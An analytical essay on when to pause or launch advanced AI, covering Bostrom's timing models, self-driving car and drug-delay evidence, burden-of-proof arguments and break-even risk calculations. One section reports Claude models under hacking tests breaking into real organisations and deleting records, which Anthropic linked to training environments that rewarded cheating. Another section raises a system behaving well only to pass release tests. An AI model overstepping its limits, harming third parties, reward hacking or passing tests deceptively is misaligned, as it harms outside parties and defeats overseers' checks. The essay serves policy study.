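In the last model, nobody knows how dangerous the finished system is. Bostrom assumes the risk is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1% to 99%. Researchers run a test each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth, and the system's chance of failing equals its current risk. A system with a 20% risk passes four times out of five. Tests like these can identify a very dangerous system but can't reliably tell a 10% risk from a 20% one.

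Testing creates option value by replacing a fixed launch date with a rule for responding to evidence. It can lengthen or shorten the pause. In the scenario with five years to go, tests lengthen the average pause from 1.3 years to 3.2 and lower the average risk at launch from 20.2% to 17.3%. In another, where the system already exists, they shorten the pause from 6.3 years to 4.2 and raise the risk from 15.4% to 16.9%, because people no longer wait so long to launch systems that keep passing.

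The gains are small, at most 3.6% of the total value, partly because Bostrom assumes weak and infrequent tests. Better tests would be worth more. But the assumption that dangerous systems usually fail the tests may be too optimistic, because a system that behaved well in order to be released could pass every time. Tests are also useless, as Bostrom points out, if the developer launches regardless of the results.

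### The old, the young and the poor

People who expect to die soon have less to lose from a dangerous launch and less time to wait for a safer one. In the basic model, with a starting risk of 50% and 10% progress, someone with ten years left should want a launch after about four months, while someone with 60 years left should want to wait almost 13 years. Poor and sick people may also have more to gain from a better life. Bostrom therefore thinks giving extra weight to the worst off, as many theories of fairness do, would favour an earlier date.

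Bostrom considers the opposite view, that about 70 years is a full life and living longer adds little. If so, the young have the most to lose, and the best date is much later. He rejects this view because people's low expectations of old age may come from illness and loneliness, which AI might cure. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most a month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study is good evidence that very old people want to go on living, but gives little indication of how much anyone would value their 900th year.

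Bostrom thinks that concern for relatives gives people roughly equal reasons to wait and to hurry. Grandparents may want to wait for their grandchildren's sake, but grandchildren may want to hurry to save their grandparents. This covers only relatives who are already alive. A young couple who hope to have children have a further reason to fear extinction, and the models leave it out.

### How a pause could go wrong

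In Bostrom's models, one person can set the launch date. He stresses that nobody can do this in reality, and that attempts to delay AI could themselves do harm. If a pause came too early and seemed pointless, people might refuse a later one that would do more good. If chips and algorithms kept improving during a pause, AI might advance dangerously fast afterward. An exemption for national security could shift the work to the military. Rules could produce paperwork instead of safety. The push for delay could also lead AI companies to unite against their critics and sideline their own safety researchers.

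Bostrom is most attracted to a pause in which a leading developer uses its lead to take extra precautions, because it ends automatically when a rival catches up. But he sees leads of only a few months. A government moratorium could last longer, but would be more likely to outlive its purpose. An international ban might become permanent, or the body needed to enforce it might turn totalitarian. He is more hopeful about a short, agreed halt to large training runs in the United States and China, with inspectors to confirm that the biggest data centres are idle.

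A pause could also continue indefinitely without anyone intending it. Each new group in charge may postpone the launch again if its members are healthy enough to prefer waiting. Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent this unless a single company or an international body controlled the date.

These are mostly reasons to design a pause carefully. Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely any of the failures are, and he mentions that campaigns for a pause might do some good even if they fail, such as by attracting money for safety research. His warnings also don't depend on the timing models, since a ban that never ends is a concern even if the best wait is 20 years, and so is a rushed launch even if the best wait is six months.

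### Killing 97% to save 3%

The sharpest objection came from a reader who had noticed a footnote in which Bostrom lets the probability of doom stand for the expected fraction of people the launch kills. In his simplest model, as in Jones's, a 97% chance that everyone dies is therefore equivalent to a plan that is certain to kill 97% of people and give the rest 1,400 more years. Almost everyone would find the plan monstrous, but the reader argued that it is better than the gamble for anyone who cares even slightly about future generations, because the surviving 3% could have children and rebuild.

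Bostrom answered that his later models account for more factors. He also said that going out to kill people may be morally different from allowing technology to progress, and that the plan would leave some people with far longer lives than others. Both distinctions are reasonable, but launching a system that one thinks may kill everyone goes beyond allowing progress, and neither distinction affects the point about survivors. The reader added that the same comparison works for the lower risks in the more careful models. For example, with a starting risk of 50% and progress of 5% a year, launch comes at a risk of 32% in the basic timing model.

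### What people want besides a longer life

When Bostrom posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong, Jan Kulveit objected that existing people have wishes that years of life don't capture, such as wanting their children to be happy and the world not to end. Bostrom agreed that people have these wishes. He said that his discussion of family covered the wish for happy children, and that the wish for the world not to end belonged in an analysis of existential risk, which he had set aside.

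Readers disagreed about how much this leaves out. Bostrom argued that governments act more as if they served their present citizens than everyone who might ever live, and that their debts may even make later generations worse off. Another reader replied that if everyone became infertile but otherwise lived happily, practically any politician would call it a catastrophe, though nobody's life would be shorter. Both can be right, because people may care much more about the living than about distant generations and still think that the end of humanity is far worse than the deaths it involves.

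Even modest concern for the future makes the preferred delay much longer. In the basic model, suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year. People willing to give up a tenth of their own life expectancy to make humanity's survival more likely would then wait almost 20 years instead of 9.4, and the risk at launch would fall from 19% to about 6%.

Häggström, who described the paper as a shock, doubts that people would accept such risks even for themselves. He imagines asking the average person what risk of dying in an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000. He expects them to be baffled rather than to answer 95%, 20% or even 1%. He also complains that Bostrom says nothing about consent. The comparison with surgery is weakest here, because nobody could opt out of a launch the way a patient can refuse an operation.

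Kulveit had raised a similar problem, and Bostrom replied that analysing the trade-offs can help whoever makes the decision, just as it helps a patient. He added that the real decision will probably come from a far from ideal process. His reply is a good defence of the analysis, but it doesn't give anyone the right to launch.

### The view he set aside

Häggström also accuses Bostrom of preparing a way to deny responsibility, since he can always attribute reckless recommendations to the person-affecting view. Bostrom did say on the forum that he wouldn't argue that this view is correct, or that he would endorse it all things considered. He thinks it could be one part of a more complicated ethical view, and he writes in the paper that its analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

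Bostrom is not always so careful. In his conclusion, he calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" without adding that it applies only if future people don't count. In the working paper, he says it is "clear" that life expectancy is higher if superintelligence comes reasonably soon, where the forum version has "plausible". When Kulveit predicted that people would quote the paper as a general case for acceleration, Bostrom agreed this was plausible.

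Bostrom says that he may never write the impersonal analysis, but an earlier model indicates what it might look like. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs the danger from AI against the danger that something else destroys civilisation while people wait. If, for illustration, other dangers have a one-in-a-thousand chance of destroying civilisation each year, and the risk from AI starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, humanity should wait about 38 years, until the risk from AI is just under 1%. Binder was surprised by how easily accepting a risk of a few percent could be rational for humanity as a whole, and worried that selfish actors would accept more.

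An impersonal view favours long delays only if extinction by AI would destroy most of the value of the future. *The standard case for delaying AI appears to rest on non-utilitarian assumptions* contrasts AI with an asteroid, which would kill everyone and prevent any later civilisation, whereas AIs that replaced humanity might build their own. Anyone who would welcome such successors, as the founders of e/acc came close to doing, has much less reason to wait. But they would also have to accept the death of everyone alive, the outcome Bostrom's patient has surgery to avoid.

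## What delay and haste have cost so far

Jones and Bostrom had to assume how many lives AI would save. There is now some evidence, though it comes from systems far less powerful than those they had in mind. Andreessen's charge that slowing AI is "a form of murder" depends on this kind of evidence.

### Driverless cars

Self-driving cars are the easiest case to measure, since governments have counted road deaths for decades. In 2017 Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, an American research institute, asked how safe the cars should be before anyone could buy one. Their report, *The Enemy of Good*, compares selling them once they are 10% safer than the average driver with waiting for much safer ones. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) gives this pair of scenarios:

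| | Early sale | Late sale |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020, 10% safer than people | 2040, nearly perfect |
| Cars drive 80% of American miles | 40 years later | 30 years later |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

The 20-year wait leads to 520,000 more deaths, or 26,000 for each year of delay. In the early scenario, the cars learn from the miles they drive and are about 90% safer than human drivers by 2035, so waiting delays both their use and their improvement. Kalra and Groves ran 500 scenarios, and selling the cars early saved more lives in the long term in every one.

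That result partly follows from the model's assumptions. In the model, the cars are already safer than human drivers when they go on sale and keep improving, so every mile they take over from a human driver saves lives. The model doesn't cover the decision whether to release a car that might turn out to be far more dangerous than a human driver, which is closer to the decision about frontier AI.

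Kalra also warned that a backlash after one crash could stop the whole industry, and thought the best policy probably lay between the two. (RAND disclosed that her spouse ran a company developing autonomous vehicles.) Something like this backlash has happened twice, so haste can cause delay too. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and in 2023 a car from General Motors' Cruise dragged a woman whom another vehicle had hit. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) write in *Rise of the machines* that those two crashes were enough to shut down both programmes.

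The best evidence on how safe the cars are comes from Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving project and publishes its driverless mileage. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed study, covers 56.7 million miles without a human driver, up to January 2025. It compares Waymo's crashes with police-reported crashes involving the same types of vehicle on the same types of road in the same places. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that the largest reduction in the study was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

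Teoh and colleagues work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, so their study is a useful independent check. Driverless-car companies had to report scrapes that most people would never mention to the police, so the researchers read the descriptions of 736 crashes and kept only those that a reasonable person would have reported. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these in about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024, or 1.3 per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas had about 4.1 per million, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower.

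According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. About half of the Waymo cars in these crashes were empty, so fewer people could be injured. Both comparisons exclude freeways, and they apply only to Waymo because its competitors don't publish comparable mileage.

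In more recent figures, Waymo reports that by June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver, with 82% fewer injury crashes and 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had. Waymo says this still isn't enough driving to measure the effect on deaths alone. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, and more than 37,000 people died on their roads in 2016, which is roughly one death per 86 million miles. At that rate, people driving Waymo's distance would have had about three deaths, so a difference of one or two would greatly change the comparison. Researchers therefore have to infer the lives saved from the injuries avoided, even in this case, which is the easiest to measure.

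Crash rates also leave out some harms. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) points to robotaxis that blocked emergency vehicles or passed school buses, and to the traffic they add by driving around empty. Waymo replies that total driving would have to grow by more than 80% to cancel out the safety benefit. This understates its case, because with 82% fewer injury crashes per mile, a robotaxi would have to drive more than five miles for every human mile it replaced to cancel out the benefit. The comparison is much less favourable if its passengers would otherwise have taken a train or bus.

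A rule that kept cars this safe off the road would therefore injure people, and probably kill some. The Mercatus estimates of deaths from regulatory delay assumed that driverless cars would be much safer than human drivers, and that assumption now looks right for one company, Waymo. But the benefit so far is small. By Waymo's count, its driverless miles have prevented about 55 crashes with serious injuries or deaths. Waymo opened its service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, the year of RAND's early scenario, but its cars have driven in total less than 0.01% of the distance Americans drive in a year. Something besides a lack of permission to operate has clearly limited how much they drive.

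### New drugs and an AI that renews prescriptions

Medicine matters more to the argument about lives, but there is less evidence. The best-known AI-designed drug is rentosertib, which Insilico Medicine developed for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. According to Insilico Medicine (2026), patients in an early trial who took 60 mg once a day could breathe out an average of 98.4 mL more air after 12 weeks. The disease normally reduces this amount. Insilico launched a phase III programme in July 2026. Phase III trials test a drug in larger groups of patients, usually against a placebo or the standard treatment.

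Few AI-designed drugs have got that far. IntuitionLabs cites an analysis from a 2026 cancer conference that counted 117 AI-enabled treatments in human trials. Sixty had completed phase I, which mainly tests safety, but only eight had completed phase II, which looks for signs that a treatment works. Many of the others are still in progress, so they haven't necessarily failed. PharmaVoice reports that AI-developed drugs tend to do better than traditional ones in phase I, but the advantage might not last in phase II.

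Designing a molecule faster shortens only part of the wait for a new drug. Human trials and official review often take six to eight years. Suppose discovery and laboratory work take five years and everything after that takes seven. If AI halved the first part, patients would get the drug two and a half years sooner, but they would still wait seven years even if AI made the first part instant. Rentosertib entered human trials around the start of 2022 and took over four more years to reach phase III.

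AI might help more by reducing failures. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach patients. If better choices of molecule raised the success rate from 10% to 20%, the same number of trials would produce twice as many medicines, even if each trial took as long as before. AI can also help researchers recruit patients and analyse results, but a trial that measures three-year survival still has to last three years. Someone who wants cures sooner might therefore achieve more by reforming drug trials than by opposing rules on frontier AI.

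Utah has found a way to be cautious about medical AI without keeping it from patients. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the office can adjust how an existing rule applies to one product for a limited, supervised period if the agency that regulates the field agrees. One such agreement lets an AI system from Doctronic renew routine prescriptions. According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, physicians check the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs. After that, the system can act alone, and reviewers check a random sample of about 10%.

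These checks can find common mistakes but not rare ones. If physicians find no errors in 250 renewals, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, by a statistical rule of thumb that divides three by the number of cases. The later samples should reveal rarer problems, and in the meantime each mistake affects only one patient, whose pharmacist might catch it. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board sent a letter of concern about the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce replied the next day in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026).

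### What a frontier rule would delay

Neither Waymo's service nor rentosertib depended on the largest general models. Before ChatGPT existed, Waymo was already carrying passengers without a driver and rentosertib was in human trials. The pause campaigners wanted in 2023 wouldn't have stopped either. A rule on training the largest models wouldn't have to delay systems like these, though a badly drafted law could.

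The best reply is that general models contribute to progress in every field. Scientists use them to write code, search the literature and plan experiments, and Waymo's researchers have built an experimental driving model on Google's Gemini. The loss from delaying better models would be spread across thousands of projects, and most of it would go unnoticed. Citing cars and drugs that companies developed before these models were available doesn't refute this argument. But how strong it is depends on how much of the extra capability turns into things people use.

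Software is a good place to look, because programmers adopted AI early and leave detailed records. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They matched each developer who started using an AI tool with one who had been similarly active a year earlier, before AI tools were so common. For developers who used all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, output rose as follows:

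| Measure | Multiple of previous level |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes proposed for a project) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Software releases | 1.3 |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues favour the explanation that people still have to review the code and decide what to release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which makes one a poor replacement for the other. With that elasticity, if code and human review matter equally at one stage of production, doubling the code without adding any review would raise output by about 21%, and an unlimited amount of code would raise it by only 26%.

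The effect on users was smaller still. Demirer and colleagues looked at four large app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps rose moderately overall, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need time to find them. The study doesn't cover software that companies build for their own use and measures quality only indirectly, so it may miss some of the benefit.

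Delaying a model can do harm even if its benefits take years to arrive. If every cure arrives ten years after the model that made it possible, delaying the model by a year delays the cure by a year. Delay does less harm when there is already a backlog of untested discoveries. If laboratories have more promising molecules than they can afford to test, a model that designs even more will help few patients until someone pays for more trials. Critics who count a year of lost lives for each year of delay assume there is no such backlog.

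### When models under test attacked real systems

Haste has also done harm, and several examples became public in the summer of 2026. After OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a closed test environment, Anthropic searched its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models taking tests of hacking skill had broken into the systems of three real organisations. The tests had fictional targets, but a configuration mistake had left the models connected to the internet. In one incident, a model copied a real company's user data and deleted records. In August, Britain's AI Security Institute reported a separate incident from its own testing.

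Haste seems to have contributed, though it wasn't the only cause, since people can misconfigure a test even when they aren't rushing. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic says that by spring it was producing training environments, the practice tasks on which models learn, faster than it could check them. Some rewarded cheating. The company suspects that such flaws made its models more willing to do harm in order to finish a task. To test this, it deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed environments. In simulations, that model behaved much worse than the models Anthropic had released.

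Anthropic's corrections give a rare indication of how much time and staff precautions take. In April, before anyone knew about the incidents, the company froze changes to its training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them. It also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security and related work and paused most new product features. After the incidents, it stopped outside hacking tests of unreleased models and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. It added monitors that can block a model's actions in real time, and asked outside testers to cut off internet access by default and confirm that each task has a solution. By August 31, the outside tests and most of the training had resumed. These pauses lasted weeks and probably did not delay any cure by much.

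In July Anthropic thought the models had attacked real targets because they believed they were in a simulation. By September, after a closer investigation, it had concluded that they tended to dismiss evidence that the targets were real. Its tests before release hadn't revealed that the models could misbehave this seriously. When Anthropic recreated part of the worst incident in a simulation, the model responsible took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. That is a large improvement, but the newer models could still do the same thing, and they may behave differently outside a simulation.

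Supporters of trial and error can fairly say that the method worked here. The harm was limited, developers learned from it, and newer models behaved better. The incidents are also only weak evidence that catastrophe is near. Anthropic found that its models kept to their assigned tasks, didn't coordinate with one another and didn't try to hide what they had done.

But recoverable incidents are poor evidence of how likely an unrecoverable one is. Road safety researchers can use injuries to estimate deaths because they have records of millions of crashes that include both. Nobody has a similar ratio of small AI incidents to catastrophes, and nobody would survive the worst kind of catastrophe to calculate one. The corrections also depended on Anthropic having complete records and being able to stop its models. One incident happened in January 2026, and the company didn't find it until August,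 even though the model hadn't concealed anything. Seven months is a tolerable delay for repairing the damage from a stolen database, but it could be far too long if a system had copied itself elsewhere or was hiding what it had done.

Human bottlenecks may slow some of AI's harms less than they slow its benefits. A new drug has to pass trials, and new software needs reviewers and users. AI can cause damage through cyberattacks much faster than it can produce a medicine. In Anthropic's incidents, the models worked for about 10 to 34 hours per run, and nobody had to approve the attacks. Other dangers would still meet physical obstacles, since a terrorist with a design for a pathogen would need a laboratory and the skill to use it.

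## What each side must show once some risk is granted

Waymo's cars have driven hundreds of millions of miles, and researchers still can't directly measure their effect on deaths. There will be much less evidence about an AI pause or catastrophe, so much depends on who has to supply it, how good it has to be, and what happens if it stays inconclusive. These are separate questions, though people call them all the burden of proof, and lawmakers can combine the answers in different ways.

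### Evidence, standard and default

In a criminal trial, the prosecution must supply the evidence and prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and the defendant goes free if the jury isn't sure. American drug law requires the manufacturer to supply the evidence and keeps the drug off the market if the trials are inconclusive. California's SB 53 requires developers to supply information about catastrophic risk, but lets them release a model even if that information is inconclusive. Someone who objects to "reversing the burden of proof" may therefore have no objection to SB 53.

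Developers should supply evidence about danger whatever the default is, because they have the model, the records and the staff who built it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* adds an argument from the legal scholar Alessandra Arcuri that a company allowed to sell a product until somebody proves it harmful has an incentive not to look for harm. Arcuri would share the burden by requiring some evidence of serious harm from people who want a restriction and certain information from companies seeking approval. A company that says a rule will ruin it should likewise have to disclose its expenses, because it knows them far better than legislators do.

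Any standard of evidence trades false alarms against missed dangers. Making a virus scanner stricter, for example, stops more viruses but also blocks more harmless programs. Scientists usually take more care to avoid false alarms, but a regulator may reasonably worry more about missed dangers. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it a misconception that precaution requires absolute proof of safety, since innovators only have to reach some threshold. But the Wingspread statement specified no threshold, and the 2023 pause letter asked for safety "beyond a reasonable doubt", so critics had grounds for expecting a very high threshold.

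The default can also fall between approval and a ban. When toxicologists lack data on people, they usually take the dose that animals tolerated and divide it by 100. A developer could similarly release a model to a limited number of users until there is better evidence.

### A precaution that passes its own test

The philosopher Neil Manson argued in 2002 that every precautionary principle has to specify how bad the damage must be, how much people must know about its cause, and what they should do. Turner and Hartzell (2004), in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*, describe his objection to what he called the catastrophe principle, which calls for precaution whenever a catastrophe is merely possible. The principle has the same weakness as Pascal's wager. For all anyone knows, God punishes people who believe only to avoid hell, and a precaution might likewise cause a catastrophe.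 AI might kill everyone, but banning it might start a war or leave humanity without the vaccine it needs in a later pandemic. The catastrophe principle therefore counts against both building AI and banning it.

Requiring stronger evidence avoids this problem, but Turner and Hartzell point out that too strong a requirement makes the principle useless in the uncertain cases it was meant for. Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, looks for a version in between. He starts from the idea that uncertainty shouldn't be a reason for inaction against a serious threat. People then fill in the three blanks to suit the case, as long as the precaution is proportionate, which for Steel means consistent and efficient. Consistency requires that the version of the principle that justifies a precaution doesn't also recommend against it. Efficiency means preferring the less costly of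 the consistent precautions.

Suppose the version of the precautionary principle is "restrict any activity if there is credible evidence that it could cause human extinction". A rule requiring developers to test their models passes, because nobody has credible evidence that testing could kill everyone. A worldwide ban enforced by air strikes is much more doubtful, because bombing a nuclear power's data centres could start a nuclear war. If testing gives enough protection, the efficiency requirement also rules out a pause.

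Because disease doesn't threaten extinction, deaths from delayed cures count under this version of the principle only when people choose between precautions that already satisfy it. A critic can fairly object that this wording settles the argument in advance. If the principle covered anything that could cause millions of deaths, it might apply to a year's pause as well as to AI, and would then recommend both pausing and not pausing. Steel proposes raising the standard of evidence just enough to remove the conflict. People would then have to compare the evidence for deaths from AI with the evidence for deaths from the pause, which is much of what the critic wanted.

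Manson reviewed Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*. He complains that Steel counts severe harm to many millions of people as a catastrophe, but not the loss of 1% to 3.5% of world output, and doesn't explain how to compare the two. He also thinks Steel's approach counts the same harm more than once, because cautious scientists would report to cautious regulators. If evaluators tripled a risk estimate to be safe and legislators then allowed for three times the reported risk, developers would face a ninefold margin that nobody had chosen. It would be better to apply the margin once and state its size.

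Steel also finds many historical cases of severe harm from too little precaution, and relatively few of useful technologies held back by too much. This gives some support to a cautious default, but the count is probably biased towards precaution, because doctors could identify the victims of asbestos, while nobody can list the products that companies never developed.

### What the three positions require

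Someone who denies the risk outright has to show that it is negligible, and what counts as negligible depends on how burdensome the proposed precaution is. Critics who argue that precaution would do more harm than the risk often only estimate AI's benefits. They also have to show how much of those benefits the precaution would delay and for how long, and compare that loss with the reduction in risk.

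An advocate of a measure has to show both that a risk exists and that the measure would reduce it by enough to justify the cost. Suppose researchers put the chance of catastrophe at 5%, and the advocate claims that an annual audit would lower it to 4%. The advocate has to explain which faults the auditors would find, what the developer would do about them, and why a less careful rival wouldn't release a similar system anyway.

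### What a year's delay has to achieve

Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year. (Statistics Times' *World death and birth rate* (2026) gives 63.6 million for 2026, which would change the results below by less than 3%.) Suppose that AI would eventually prevent a fraction f of these deaths, and that a measure delays every cure by a year. The delay then costs f × 62 million lives, even if the cures arrive gradually. Our World in Data (2023) puts the world's population at about 8.2 billion, so the delay saves more lives than it costs if

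Δp × 8.2 billion > f × 62 million

| Deaths that AI would prevent | Lives lost to a year's delay | Cut in extinction risk needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| All of them (f = 1) | 62 million | 0.76 percentage points |
| A tenth (f = 0.1) | 6.2 million | 0.076 points |
| About 2% (f = 0.02) | 1.2 million | 0.015 points |

Nobody knows f, but some forecasts bear on it. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports a panel's answers from June and July 2026. The median expert expected tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 1.65 million people in 2050 if AI progress is slow, and 500,000 if it is rapid. The difference is about 2% of all annual deaths today. The median expert also expected American life expectancy in 2100 to be 85 with slow progress and 95 with rapid progress. In a population of stable size, that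 would mean about a tenth fewer deaths each year. So 0.1 is a defensible value for f, at least in the long run, whereas a value of 1 would require AI to prevent nearly all deaths.

The calculation leaves out a good deal:

- **Future generations.** On an impersonal view, a smaller cut in risk is enough.
- **Years of life.** Many of the people who die each year are old, while the average person alive has about 40 years left. If cures gave the people they saved ten more years each, the break-even figure for f = 1 would fall from 0.76 points to 0.19. If AI also stopped ageing, everyone would have centuries to lose, and the figure would go back up to nearly 0.76.
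- **Other benefits.** Higher incomes and less illness make delay more costly.
- **Risks from the delay itself.** A careless rival, or another disaster that AI could have helped to prevent, would reduce Δp.

Any of these could change the answer severalfold, and the models by Jones and Bostrom include some of them. The calculation shows which numbers the decision whether to pause depends on, but it isn't enough to settle that decision.

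It also shows when denying the risk is enough to reject a delay. If f is 1, anyone who puts the risk below 0.76%, or about one in 130, can reject a year's delay without asking how well it would work. But if f is 0.1, a rule that delays everything by a single day leads to about 17,000 deaths, and a denier would have to put the risk below one in 480,000 to reject it on the same grounds. Denial is therefore weakest against the measures that would lead to the fewest deaths. Once both sides grant a risk of a few percent, agreeing that it exists doesn't help them choose between a day's delay and a ten-year ban, so they have to argue about magnitudes.

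### How far apart the experts are

In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, with the middle 90% of answers ranging from 0% to 70%. A critic can accurately quote the median, and a campaigner the mean. Kauk also put the question to 241 language models, whose answers had a median of 10% and varied much less. Those answers are poor evidence about the risk because the models are probably repeating published polls, but people who ask a chatbot may still come to believe in a consensus that doesn't exist.

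Superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events, tend to give lower estimates of AI risk than specialists. In a 2022 tournament that Rose Hadshar helped write up, they put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, while experts in the field put it at 3%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project among 22 people who disagreed about the risk. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, more than 160 times the sceptics' estimate of 0.12%.

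Some individual researchers are more pessimistic. According to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly puts it at 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists well-known people whose estimates run from 10% to 99.9%. Such lists aren't representative samples, because people who think the risk is tiny have less reason to announce an estimate.

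Williams's condition matters because p is the probability if nobody adopts the measure. Most of the other estimates are overall forecasts, so they already account for the precautions the forecaster expects. Someone who says 5% may believe the risk would be 15% without those precautions.

The next table shows how much of the risk a year's delay would have to remove. It treats every estimate as a probability that everyone dies, although some include outcomes people would survive.

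| Group | Estimated risk | Share to remove if f = 1 | Share to remove if f = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics in the 22-person project | 0.12% | More than all of it | 63% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.38% | More than all of it | 20% |
| Experts, 2022 | 3% | 25% | 2.5% |
| AI researchers, 2023 (median) | 5% | 15% | 1.5% |
| Concerned group in the 22-person project | 20% | 3.8% | 0.4% |

Two people could agree that f is 0.1 and that a year of safety research would remove a tenth of the risk, and still disagree about whether to delay. The delay would be well worth having if the risk were 3%, but it would cause more deaths than it prevented if the risk were 0.38%.

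The definition of a catastrophe can matter as much as its probability. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel 2026) reports a study of 272 experts. According to a summary, *Prioritizing risks from AI*, they saw a more than 10% chance of catastrophe within five years from each of 18 of the 24 kinds of AI risk. But the study counted a million deaths, or a loss of $100 billion, as a catastrophe. If f is 0.1, a year's delay results in 6.2 million deaths, so delaying wouldn't be worthwhile even if it prevented a disaster that was certain to kill a million people. An advocate who quotes the 10% and then talks about extinction is combining the probability of one event with the death toll of another.

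The Forecasting Research Institute's panel has also estimated risk, which allows a rough comparison with its forecasts of benefits. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2% with slow progress and 10% with rapid progress. Those extra eight points amount to at least 66 million expected deaths. If the whole world shared the expected American gain in life expectancy, rapid progress would prevent about 6 million deaths a year and offset the extra expected deaths in about 11 years. If the catastrophe killed everyone, offsetting them would take more than a century. We can't tell from the forecasts which figure is closer, because "more than a tenth" covers both. Governments also can't just choose slow progress over rapid progress, so the eight points aren't the reduction in risk (Δp) that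 any law would achieve.

Precise figures from either side can therefore mislead. A critic who says a year's delay kills 62 million people has assumed that f is 1. An advocate of a pause who says it would save 160 million lives because the risk is 2% has assumed that the pause removes all of that risk.

### Avoiding the comparison

A critic who combines flat denial with the argument from cost is being evasive if they switch between the two whenever somebody asks for evidence, because they never have to defend an estimate of the risk or of the benefits. For example, the critic might answer a question about how large the danger is by saying that AI will cure cancer, then respond that it is only software when asked whether a system that powerful might be dangerous.

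Critics can combine the two arguments honestly by assigning probabilities, so that evidence can change their position. Suppose a critic is 90% sure that catastrophe is impossible and would otherwise put the risk at 5%. Then p is 0.5%. If f is 1, this is too low to justify a year's delay, but a three-month delay would be worthwhile if it removed about 38% of the risk. Advocates can be evasive too, for instance by defending a pause on the grounds of extinction risk and then citing deepfakes when asked for proof, even though a pause in training new models would do little to stop deepfakes.

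Other people avoid the comparison by treating any risk above zero as decisive. A 2016 essay on the website of IEET, a technology think tank, likened arguments about existential risk to Pascal's wager, as Etzioni did in 2020. The analogy fits only people who rely on the mere possibility of disaster. *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* points out that, unless a precautionary principle makes an exception for small risks, the slightest increase in catastrophic risk could outweigh any benefit. But if a law ignored every increase below 0.01 percentage points, a developer could take a hundred steps of 0.009 points each and add almost a full point of risk. Critics of precaution make the opposite mistake when they treat any cost as decisive. Andreessen claims that any deceleration will cost lives. That may well be true, but it may also be true that any acceleration will cost lives.

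Counting future generations makes L so large that even a tiny reduction in risk could justify a delay, but it also magnifies any danger that the delay creates. If a thousand future lives depend on each present one, a year's delay with f at 1 has to cut the risk by only about one in 130,000. But if the delay also raised the chance of extinction by one in 130,000, through war or a rival's carelessness, the benefit would be gone. When L is that large, the harm from delayed cures hardly matters, and the advocate mainly has to show that the measure lowers the total risk. That is harder to show for a halt in one country than for a testing requirement, which gives a rival much less time to catch up.
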